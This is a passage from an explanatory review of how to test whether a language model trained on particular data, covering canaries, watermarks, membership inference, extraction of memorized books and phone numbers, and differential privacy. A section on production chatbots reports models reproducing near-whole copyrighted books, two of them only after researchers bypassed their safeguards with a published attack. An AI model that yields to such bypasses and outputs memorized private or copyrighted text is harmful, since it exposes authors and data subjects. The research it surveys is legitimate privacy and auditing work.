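The test assumes that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. Real files can break this assumption, for example if the questions carry serial numbers or similar ones stand next to each other, because any competent model assigns such an order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues ran into this problem with MMLU, a general knowledge test made up of 57 separate files. Their method flagged 14 of the files on two models that could not have trained on them, since one was older than MMLU and the other was trained only on biomedical literature.

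They therefore advise dataset makers to shuffle the questions before publication and to announce that they did. Shuffling guarantees that the assumption holds and makes the published order a canary. The number of possible orders for 1,000 questions has more than 2,500 digits.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A hidden string or a shuffled list suits some kinds of data. For ordinary prose, the owner can randomize the choice of words. The method comes from watermarking, which companies use to recognize text written by their own models. The owner has a language model paraphrase each document. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the tokens just before it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list in a random-looking way, then raises the probability of the green tokens.

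Suppose that after "Judges read" the model would choose "long" with a probability of 80% and "lengthy" with 20%, and that the key puts "lengthy" on the green list and "long" on the red one. The software adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its probability by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If δ is 4, the factor is about 55, and the probability of "lengthy" rises to 93%. The lists change at the next word. A reader sees normal prose, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find far more than chance would produce.

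A model trained on such text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens. *Radioactive data (2020)* introduced a similar idea for images, and researchers now call the effect radioactivity. To measure it, the owner feeds the marked text to the suspected model and records, at each position, whether the token that the model considers most likely is on the green list. If half of the vocabulary is green, T positions should give about T/2 green tokens, and the distance from chance is

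z = (number of green tokens − T/2) / (√T/2)

If 50.5% of 100,000 tokens are green, z is 3.2, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 1,300 tries. The preference is far too weak to notice in a single passage. Zhang and colleagues regard the secret key as another random canary and cite an experiment that detected the trace when 5% of the training text carried a watermark, but no newspaper makes up that much of a large model's pre-training data.

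### Comparing public and private versions

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, tested much smaller shares. In their method, STAMP, the owner paraphrases each document several times with a different key each time, publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model that never trained on the documents has no reason to prefer the published versions. For each document, the owner computes the difference

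d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

Perplexity rises and falls with the loss, so d should be negative on average if the developer trained on the public versions. A t-test checks whether it is. Each document is its own comparison, so differences in difficulty between documents cancel out.

Rastogi and colleagues paraphrased four benchmarks with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and mixed the public versions into 6.7 billion tokens of web text. They then continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on this mixture. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data (fewer than 67,000 tokens). The table gives the p-values.

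| Benchmark | STAMP | Same test, paraphrases without a watermark | Dataset inference, private versions as held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 0.00028 | 0.005 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.30 |

Membership scores for single texts had an AUC of about 0.5 in the same experiment. The watermark helped because it pushes the paraphrases towards less predictable words, which a model remembers better, and makes the versions differ more from each other. The method also worked on ordinary prose. The p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹² for 500 scientific abstracts, which made up about 105,000 of 3.3 billion tokens, and 0.002 for 44 posts from a newsletter.

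Rastogi and colleagues checked for false positives by testing a Pythia model that had not seen the marked data, and by testing the contaminated models on other texts marked with the same public keys. The p-values in these 12 checks ranged from 0.07 to 0.73.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how the owner uses the keys. If the owner draws the public version separately for every document, the draws are independent, which justifies the t-test. If one key covers the whole collection, the owner has made only one draw. With five private versions, the strict bound on the false positive rate is then one in six, the chance that a model not trained on the collection would favor the public key. Any smaller p-value rests on the assumption that the model's bias toward a key varies independently from document to document.

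Authors may not want a machine to rewrite their work. Rastogi and colleagues showed 40 paraphrased abstracts to the original authors, who accepted 24 as they were, preferred four to their own versions, and wanted minor changes to 11 and major changes to one. Novelists would presumably be less tolerant of machine paraphrasing.

### Watermarks against ordinary loss

The most careful comparison of watermarks with ordinary tests is less favourable to watermarks. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 documents about invented people and events. They marked each group of documents with its own key, to simulate several owners protecting their work separately. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 131 million tokens that included the marked documents, and a matching model on the same documents without the watermark.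 The marked share of the tokens ranged from about 0.05% to 6.3%.

With 16 keys, each key covered about 94 documents. The table shows how well each test detected whether a given group had been in a model's training data.

| Passes over the marked documents | AUC, watermark | AUC, watermark, documents joined as in training | AUC, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
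| 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third column shows what the owner could achieve if they knew how the developer had cut and joined the documents into training sequences, which an outsider would not know.

The plain loss performed best by a wide margin. The documents probably suited it, since their subjects appear nowhere else on the web. It also had a matched comparison group, which a newspaper lacks.

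Kirchenbauer and colleagues then diluted the marked text in training runs of about 10 billion tokens. When the marked documents appeared once, at 0.005% of the data, the watermark test could not distinguish the marked model from its twin. It separated them clearly only after eight or 16 repetitions, up to 0.077% of the data, and only when the model was trained from scratch instead of continued from an existing one. These results are rough because each schedule had two marked and two unmarked cases. They are also less encouraging than STAMP's, which detected text that made up a smaller share of the training data and appeared only once. STAMP compares whole versions of a text, while the watermark test only counts green tokens.

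The formula for z treats each token as an independent coin flip, but the experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues also showed that a particular model, text and key can interact and break this assumption. Their remedy, called the canary bound, is to draw a million keys, including the real one, and rank them by score. If the real key ranks r-th, the p-value is r divided by a million.

Pooled over many keys, the p-values were as expected on models trained without marked data. But one of the two keys that the researchers reused in the large runs gave high scores even on these models. This does not contradict the bound, which limits how often a randomly drawn key will give such scores. Still, an owner who draws such a key may get a false positive from every model built on the same base. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners test keys in advance and keep those that don't give high scores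 on unmarked models. That is safe for the developer, but an owner could also use such a test to pick a key that does give high scores, which is another reason for a neutral party to control how the key is drawn.

### What the developer can remove

A developer can try to remove the marks. Random strings and invisible characters are the easiest to remove, because normal text does not contain them. The marks of Li and colleagues survived six standard cleaning procedures, including those behind C4 and the Pile, but a developer who knows about them can delete all invisible characters. Deduplication, which most developers already do, weakens any method that depends on repetition. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models (2024)* points out that deduplication can remove copyright traps, which are invented sentences that an author repeats many times within a document. It would also weaken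 the order test, which needs several copies of the file. The order test also fails if the developer stores each question as a separate document and shuffles them.

Changes to ordinary words are harder to detect. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces selected words with rarer synonyms, which raised the AUC of existing membership tests by 2.5% to 25.7%. But it still relies on those tests to decide membership, so it strengthens the signal without making the false positive rate known. Choosing at random between equally good versions would solve this, and *RepoMark* (2025) does so for code. The owner writes several equivalent versions of each file and publishes one at random. The owner then ranks each file's versions by the model's loss and adds up the ranks of the published ones. With two versions per file and 100 files, a model not trained on the files would have a lower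 loss on the published version about 50 times, and 65 times or more in about one case in 500.

A developer can defeat most of these methods by paraphrasing the text, because that replaces the words that carry the mark. Paraphrasing is expensive on a large scale, but some developers rewrite web text anyway to get cleaner training data. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, it is an open question whether a watermark can be both impossible for the developer to recognize and easy for a model to learn.

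Filtering, deduplication and paraphrasing make the tests miss more members, but they do not raise the false positive rate, so a developer that uses them is no more likely to be wrongly accused.

### What a positive result proves, and to whom

A positive result supports an inclusion claim only about data that somebody marked before the developer collected it. A newspaper that starts marking its articles today cannot use this method to test its archive from the past century. A negative result cannot support an exclusion claim, because the marked data may have been too rare in the training set to detect, or the developer may have cleaned it.

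A regulator could still check whether a developer respects crawling opt-outs by planting canaries on websites that have opted out and testing the developer's next model for them.

Marks can also help show where the developer got a text, which ordinary tests cannot do when copies exist elsewhere. An owner who gives each licensee a differently marked copy can see which mark the model learned. Li and colleagues planted 50 different marks in one fine-tuning set and found that they did not interfere with each other. But a site that copies a marked article copies the mark too, so the developer may have taken the article from there. Someone who has learned an owner's mark could also plant it in unrelated data to incriminate a developer, and Li and colleagues offer no protection against this attack.

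These tests leak less than ordinary membership inference, because the result concerns only material that the tester supplied. The result can still expose a trade secret, for instance if Justia had planted canaries in its court opinions and tested Grok for them. A rival could not run the same test unless Justia revealed the canaries to convince a court. Anyone can run the order test, though, by downloading a benchmark and shuffling it.

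A developer that can read the queries also learns which strings to remove before it trains the next model.

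## How the same queries can reveal text and sources

Ordinary queries can expose more than tests for planted marks can. Someone may recover training text they did not have, such as a phone number from a private email, if the model will reproduce it. This mainly harms the people the text is about and those who wrote it. Someone may also discover which sources the developer used without recovering any text, for instance by finding out that xAI trained Grok on Justia's court opinions. They usually need a copy of the source to do this, and the leak mainly harms the developer.

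### Generating candidates and ranking them

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trace the usual method of recovering training text to work on GPT-2 that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2021. The questioner first has the model generate a lot of text, most of which will be new but some of which may be memorized. The questioner then gives each passage a membership score and keeps the passages that look most like training data. A verifier uses the same kind of score, but starts with a particular text and tests whether it was in the training data.

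In the targeted version, the questioner already knows how a text begins and wants the rest. Al Sahili and colleagues used this version to measure how much the membership score contributes. Their main model was GPT-Neo, an open 1.3-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. They took 1,000 passages from a public extraction challenge, each 100 tokens long and found only once in the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it generate 20 candidates for the other 50, and picked the candidate with the best membership score. An attempt succeeded only if all 50 tokens were right.

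Ranking the candidates by the probability that the model gave them succeeded in 50.8% of attempts. Of ten more elaborate scores, including the zlib ratio and Min-K%, the best reached 51.0% and seven did worse than the plain probability. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the plain probability got 49.0% and the best score 49.2%.

Changes to the model and to the generation stage mattered more. Different ways of sampling the candidates gave success rates from 45.0% to 50.8%, and generating more candidates helped until there were about 20. The size of the model had the largest effect:

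| Model | Parameters | Continuations recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 19.8% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 50.8% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 58.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 70.6% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 29.8% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 62.5% |

The damage comes mostly from text the model has memorized and will generate, and a better membership score adds almost nothing. Hiding token probabilities from users would make the ranking harder, but the model would still write out the same text. The rates in the table don't apply to training data in general, because the challenge organizers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract.

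The scores help more at a later step, when the questioner decides which of the chosen continuations to believe. Even with the best ranking, nearly half of the 1,000 chosen continuations were wrong, and a questioner without the original text cannot tell which. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore used the scores again as a filter. The best score for this compares how probable the continuation is after the known opening with how probable it is alone. It accepted 40.9% of the correct continuations and 5% of the wrong ones, or about 232 in total, of which 208 (89%) were right. The plain probability would have accepted about 214, of which 88% would have been right, so the simplest score was again nearly as good as the best one.

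Fine-tuning on private data is the more worrying case. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. They mixed 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 that contained a phone number, some of which were repeated up to five times. They then gave each model the text before each number and recorded whether it produced the right digits. They made one attempt per number and did not rank anything.

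| Model | 1 copy of the email | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The Enron emails have been public for years, so either model may have seen some of these numbers before the fine-tuning. Earlier exposure would not explain why the rates rise with the number of copies.

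### Texts that a test can detect but nobody can extract

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a membership test detected a text and how easily the text could be extracted. They ran LiRA on their GPT-2 model of 140 million parameters and took the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members. For each text, they computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. The highest probability was only about 1 in 100,000, so a questioner would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing that continuation at least once.

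The reason is that the two attacks depend on different quantities. LiRA looks at how much training on a text changed its loss, while extraction depends on how low the loss is afterwards. The probability of generating a particular run of n tokens is

probability = e^(−n × loss)

In the earlier LiRA example, training on a text lowered its loss from 2.13 to 2.05. For a run of 50 tokens, this makes the exact wording about 55 times more probable, which LiRA can detect. But the probability after training is still only about 3 in 10⁴⁵, so the model will effectively never generate the run. Generating it once in 1,000 tries would require a loss of about 0.14 or lower, which corresponds to a probability of around 87% for each correct token. Few texts reach a loss that low after one pass through the training data.

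Almost none of those 1,000 texts could be extracted, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether extractable texts are easy to detect. They probably are, since in the experiments on GPT-Neo, where extraction often worked, membership scores separated correct continuations from wrong ones with an AUC of up to 0.91.

### How much of a book an open-weight model has memorized

Averages over a training set hide large differences between works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization book by book. It tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. Half were a random sample, and the other half were chosen to mix bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

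For each book, they moved a window of 100 tokens through the text, ten characters at a time. At each position they computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, and calculated how much of the book these passages covered. The model doesn't have to generate anything, but the method requires its weights and a copy of the book. It therefore measures what someone could extract, and reveals no new text to the person using it.

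On average, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. For most of the 200 books, the extractable passages covered less than 2% of the text. But the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Each column counts only passages that the model would produce with at least the stated probability, so it would need two tries or fewer, on average, to produce a passage in the last column.

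| Model | Book | Share covered at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

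All three models had trained on Books3, so being in the training data does not by itself make a book extractable. Model size does not fully explain the difference either, since Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorized far less of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be more heavily memorized, partly because other sources duplicate their text.

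Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly the entire book almost word for word. This is a true leak because the questioner needs only the opening to get the rest.

Two checks suggest that the method rarely counts a lucky guess as memorization. Cooper and colleagues ran it on Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. In one book from Books3, the only extractable passages were famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotes, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these novels, the most probable passage had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

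### Extracting books from deployed chatbots

Extraction from a commercial chatbot is harder, since users see only text and the developer usually trains the model to refuse such requests. But in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to output training text without giving it the opening of any document. They identified the text by matching it against a large collection of web data. The longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

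Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attempted whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four deployed models the opening of a book, asked for the continuation and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 went along with this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got around their safeguards with a published attack. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. These are their results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

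| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage (words) | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. The method failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a historical romance from 2012, and for the negative control, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

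The figures can't be used to rank the four models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorized more. The results also describe the systems during a particular few weeks, and a developer can change its filters at any time without retraining the model. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

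These experiments show that hiding token probabilities does not prevent extraction. Someone who could see only the model's text output, and so could hardly compute a loss, recovered nearly a whole novel for about $120. However, the books were all famous enough to have many copies online, and a document that appeared once in the training data would probably give results closer to those for *Sandman Slim*.

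### A disputed figure of 85% to 90%

A higher figure comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned three commercial models and reported that they could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of both book studies above, disputes the measurement. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper reports hearing from current and prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite the figure in court.

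The first objection is that the matches were too short. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction, because shorter matches can arise by chance. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more and pooled the matches from 100 generated texts for every excerpt. Under this rule, a phrase like "two cups on the table" counts as memorized wherever it occurs in the book.

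Cooper's second objection is that the questions contained detailed summaries of the passages the researchers were looking for. A capable model given the right names and events in the right order may write a few of the same words without having memorized the book. Liu and colleagues removed matches that repeated five consecutive words of the question, but this doesn't remove phrases the model put together from words scattered through the summary.

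The researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have been the obvious check. In one of their controls, they fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real books and reported nearly no extraction. Cooper points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in this control, which is hard to call near zero if the same kind of score is evidence of memorization elsewhere.

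Liu and colleagues' breakdown of matches by length partly supports both sides. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the matches covered 48.5% of a book on average. More than three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, which is close to the usual standard, so those matches covered roughly 3% of a book. A few books were far above that 3% average. In Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the text. Cooper accepts that the long matches, which run to about 460 words, are genuine, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can uncover a great deal of hidden memorization.

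Whatever the right percentage is, this procedure leaks less than it seems to, because the questioner needs the book to write the questions and again to pick the matching fragments out of the generated text and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the queries to GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, far more than a copy of the book.

### Testing a whole catalogue of sources

A rival developer may only want to know which collections a successful model was trained on, and have no interest in recovering text. Dataset inference tests for one collection at a time, but the rival can repeat it for others.

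Suppose the rival has copies of 1,000 collections that it might use for training, and the developer used 50 of them. The rival tests each one with a method that flags 95% of the collections the developer used and 1% of the others. It can expect 47.5 correct flags and 9.5 false ones. A flagged collection then has an 83% chance of being one the developer used, and an unflagged one about 0.3%, compared with 5% for any collection before the test.

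The share of hits that are correct depends heavily on the false positive rate. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for pooled tests and assumes that members score 0.1 standard deviations better than non-members.

| False positive rate | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right | Texts needed from each collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.5 | 0.95 | 98% | 4,500 |
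| 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% | 3,150 |
| 10% | 47.5 | 95 | 33% | 1,700 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the scan takes about 3.2 million texts from the suspected collections and as many matched non-members. At 1,000 tokens per text, the suspected texts come to about 3.2 billion tokens. Running them through the model would cost the rival about $3,200 at an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, or $6,300 with the non-members. This is little compared with the cost of training a large model, so it will not deter a serious competitor. Finding the matched non-members is likely to be a much bigger obstacle. Poorly matched ones probably caused the false positives on OLMo 2, so a real scan may look more like the bottom row.

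Even the result in the bottom row would be useful to a rival. About a third of the roughly 143 collections on the list are right, nearly seven times the share of good sources in the original 1,000, and the rival can try out the listed collections in small training runs of its own. A verifier who wants to accuse a developer can't rely on a test that produces two false accusations for every correct one. The same test can therefore be too weak for a court and still reveal much of a trade secret.

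The scan can find only collections that the rival has. A private archive that the developer licensed would stay off the list, although the rival might learn something by testing samples that have appeared in public. The developer can also notice millions of unusual queries and block them. If it has released the weights, however, the rival can run the scan on its own machines.

### Sources behind the extracted text

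Extracted text can point to a source. Cooper and colleagues applied their measurements to DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose developers had not disclosed whether they used Books3. All three models gave high probabilities to distinctive passages from some of the books, and the researchers concluded that the developers had trained them on at least parts of those books. They don't claim that the text came from Books3 itself, because another collection could contain the same books.

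Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two public collections of web text, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, to narrow down where the passages came from. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or in LibGen, a pirate library. They take this as strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete copies of the books, not just on excerpts quoted online.

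That seems likely for the long passages, but it does not show that the copies were pirated. The developer may have bought and scanned the books, as Anthropic did with millions of them, and a search for exact matches would miss a web copy with slightly different punctuation. The evidence is better at identifying the kind of material the developer used than its source, and the source is what competitors or the parties to a licensing dispute would want to know.

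### What a tokenizer reveals about the mixture

Some information about training data is available without any queries. Before it trains a model, a developer builds a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this thousands of times. The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order, and that order depends on the sample. Developers of open-weight models have to publish the tokenizer because nobody could run the model without it.

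An invented example shows how the order constrains the mixture. Suppose that the sample contained only English prose and computer code, and that three pairs of characters occur with these frequencies:

| Pair | Share of all pairs in prose | Share of all pairs in code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| "th" | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| "se" | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Let α be the share of code in the sample. If the first merge was the two spaces, they must have been more common than "th":

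4.0α + 0.1(1 − α) > 0.5α + 2.0(1 − α)

This is true only if α is above 35%. If the second merge was "th", it must have been more common than "se":

0.5α + 2.0(1 − α) > 1.2α + 0.6(1 − α)

This requires α to be below 67%, so two merges are enough to show that code made up between 35% and 67% of the sample. Each further merge adds more conditions like this, because the merged pair must have been more frequent than every other pair.

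The questioner estimates the frequencies from typical samples of each kind of text, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. The method reveals the proportions of broad kinds of text, such as languages or code, but cannot identify a particular collection. It also describes only the sample used to build the tokenizer, and the training data may have a different mixture, especially if the developer reused an older tokenizer. Still, a published tokenizer may disclose some of the exact mix of sources that the European Commission's template lets developers keep private.

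### Questions that return only a comparison

All of these leaks depend on how much detail the answers contain, so an obvious response is to give the verifier less detail. Researchers who audit models for discrimination have tried this. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model favours some groups over others, and an owner who doesn't want the auditor to end up with a copy of the model.

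Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. In a direct audit, the auditor submits applicants one at a time and sees each decision. In a comparative audit, the auditor submits a man and a woman together and receives only the difference between the two decisions: +1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average over many pairs equals the gap in approval rates, so if the model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the average is 0.15. An answer of 0 does not reveal whether the model approved both applicants or refused both.

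Ajarra and Basu measure how much an audit reveals by counting the models that remain possible:

leakage in bits = log₂(candidate models before the audit / candidate models after it)

If the auditor starts with 1,000 candidates and the answers rule out all but 20, the audit has leaked log₂(50), or about 5.64 bits. Ajarra and Basu tested small classifiers trained on criminal records, credit applications and student data. With the same number of questions, the comparative audit leaked substantially less than an audit that first reconstructs the model from direct answers. It was also generally more accurate after 1,000 questions, except when the reconstruction identified the model exactly.

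A comparative answer can reveal only modestly less than two direct answers. If all four combinations of decisions are equally likely, the two direct answers carry 2 bits of information and the comparative answer carries 1.5. An answer of +1 also reveals both decisions, because it can only mean that the model approved the man and refused the woman. An auditor who could then pair that man with any woman would learn the model's decision about her from the answer. Ajarra and Basu rule this out by fixing in advance how the pairs are drawn. The protection therefore comes from restricting which questions the auditor may ask as well as from revealing less in each answer.

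They also prove that finding a limited set of comparative questions that would identify any of the candidate models is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it in every case. Someone with an unlimited budget could still ask every question.

Ajarra and Basu did not test language models, but the idea carries over fairly naturally, since dataset inference already compares the average scores of two sets of texts. A developer could compute both averages and return only the difference, so the verifier would never see the token probabilities that help to confirm extracted text. The scheme would need a limit on how similar the verifier's questions may be. Otherwise, the verifier could ask about the same collection twice, with and without one article, and work out that article's loss.

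This would not hide the sources. If each of the 1,000 collections in the example has a 5% chance of being in the training data, the rival starts with about 286 bits of uncertainty about which ones the developer used, and the scan reduces that to about 62 bits. The scan gives the rival only a yes or no for each collection, which is even less detail than a difference between averages. A fairness audit can withhold the model because the auditor only needs to know the gap between groups. To check a claim about training data, the verifier often needs to know the same fact that the developer wants to keep secret.

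## How far checking can be separated from extraction

The text in the training data is easier to protect than the name of its source, because the auditor usually has a copy of the text already. A newspaper that tests a model for one of its own articles needs only a yes-or-no answer. An extractor has at most the opening and must find the rest among a vast number of possible texts. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) treats auditor and extractor as separate roles. Both can send the same queries, but only the auditor knows the text and can compute the model's loss on it.

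Suppose a private email contains a random eight-digit account number. A verifier who has the email only needs to decide whether the model was trained on it, while an extractor must pick the right number from 100 million possibilities. A model could reveal enough for the verifier to decide and still leave the extractor with little chance of finding the number. The size of this gap depends on how strongly the email can affect the model, and differential privacy gives a numerical bound on that effect.

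### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Training involves randomness, so the same data could produce many different models. The procedure has strength ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of possible models by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, it is hard to tell from the model whether the record was included. In practice, developers enforce this limit by capping how far one record can move the weights in each training step and adding random noise to the step. Practical methods also allow a tiny probability δ that the limit fails, which the calculations below leave out.

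A membership test for a given text flags some models and not others, so the limit applies directly to it:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate)

The second line comes from applying the same factor to the models the test does not flag. The false positive rate here is the rate over repeated training runs, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot measure it.

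### How hard a secret is to guess

The extractor's chances also depend on how guessable the secret was to begin with. **Min-entropy** measures this by the probability of the single most likely value:

H = −log₂(probability of the most likely value)

A random eight-digit number has 26.6 bits of min-entropy. If one person in ten chose 1234 as a PIN, a PIN would have at most 3.3 bits, however unusual everyone else's choices were. The calculation must account for what the extractor already knows. A ten-digit phone number has about 33 bits if all numbers are equally likely, but only 13 if the extractor knows the first six digits.

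With m guesses and no access to the model, the extractor succeeds with a probability of at most m × 2^(−H). Differential privacy lets the model raise this by a factor of at most e^ε. To keep the chance of extraction below a chosen risk τ, it is therefore enough that

H ≥ ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

Che and colleagues prove this for an extractor who may send any number of queries but must finish with a list of m guesses. They also show that the threshold can't be lowered in general. If all values are equally likely, τ is at most 50%, and the secret falls short of the threshold, some training procedure satisfies the guarantee but still reveals the secret with probability above τ.

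With ε = 8, 100 guesses and a risk of 1%, the first term is 11.5 bits and the second is 13.3, so a secret needs about 25 bits, or roughly 30 million equally likely values. The eight-digit account number meets this requirement, but the extractor could have up to a 3% chance of guessing a seven-digit one.

At the same ε, a membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1% could have a true positive rate of up to 99.97%. Both results come from the same factor, e⁸, or 2,981. The verifier's test starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging a model that never trained on the text, and a factor of 2,981 is enough to raise that to near-certainty. An extractor with 100 guesses among 30 million values starts from 1 in 300,000, so the same factor raises its chance to at most 1%.

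| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Min-entropy that keeps extraction below 1% with 100 guesses | Random digits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 14.7 bits | 5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 16.2 bits | 5 |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 19.1 bits | 6 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 24.8 bits | 8 |
| 16 | 8.9 million | Over 99.99% | 36.4 bits | 11 |

The last two rows are the useful ones for a verifier. In those rows, the guarantee allows a strong test of whether a single text was in the training data, while still protecting a long random secret in that text from extraction.

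Min-entropy is much harder to calculate for prose than for account numbers. It depends on the most likely wording, which may be far more probable than the actual wording, so the probability of the actual wording is a poor substitute. Che and colleagues planted strings generated by a language model, and in one experiment this shortcut wrongly placed 140 of 240 strings above the threshold when they were too guessable. On a model trained with ε = 4, prior guessing alone would have reproduced 32% of the strings below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who extracts a guessable string therefore learns little about whether the model leaks.

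### What attacks achieve under these limits

The bounds describe the worst training procedure that satisfies the guarantee, tested by the best possible attack. Real attacks do much worse. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on six datasets. Without differential privacy, the strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.98 to 1.00. At ε = 8, it fell to 0.73 on data unlike the model's pre-training data and 0.78 on similar data. At these AUCs, if the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the attack would catch only about 1% to 2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A simpler attack, which compared the model's loss with that of the original model, had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.55.

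Even the strongest attack's figures may be too high. At ε = 0.1, a sound test on randomly chosen members could not give an AUC much above 0.55, but Marek and colleagues report averages of 0.61 and 0.64. They used the best result from a search over the attack's settings, which may explain part of the excess.

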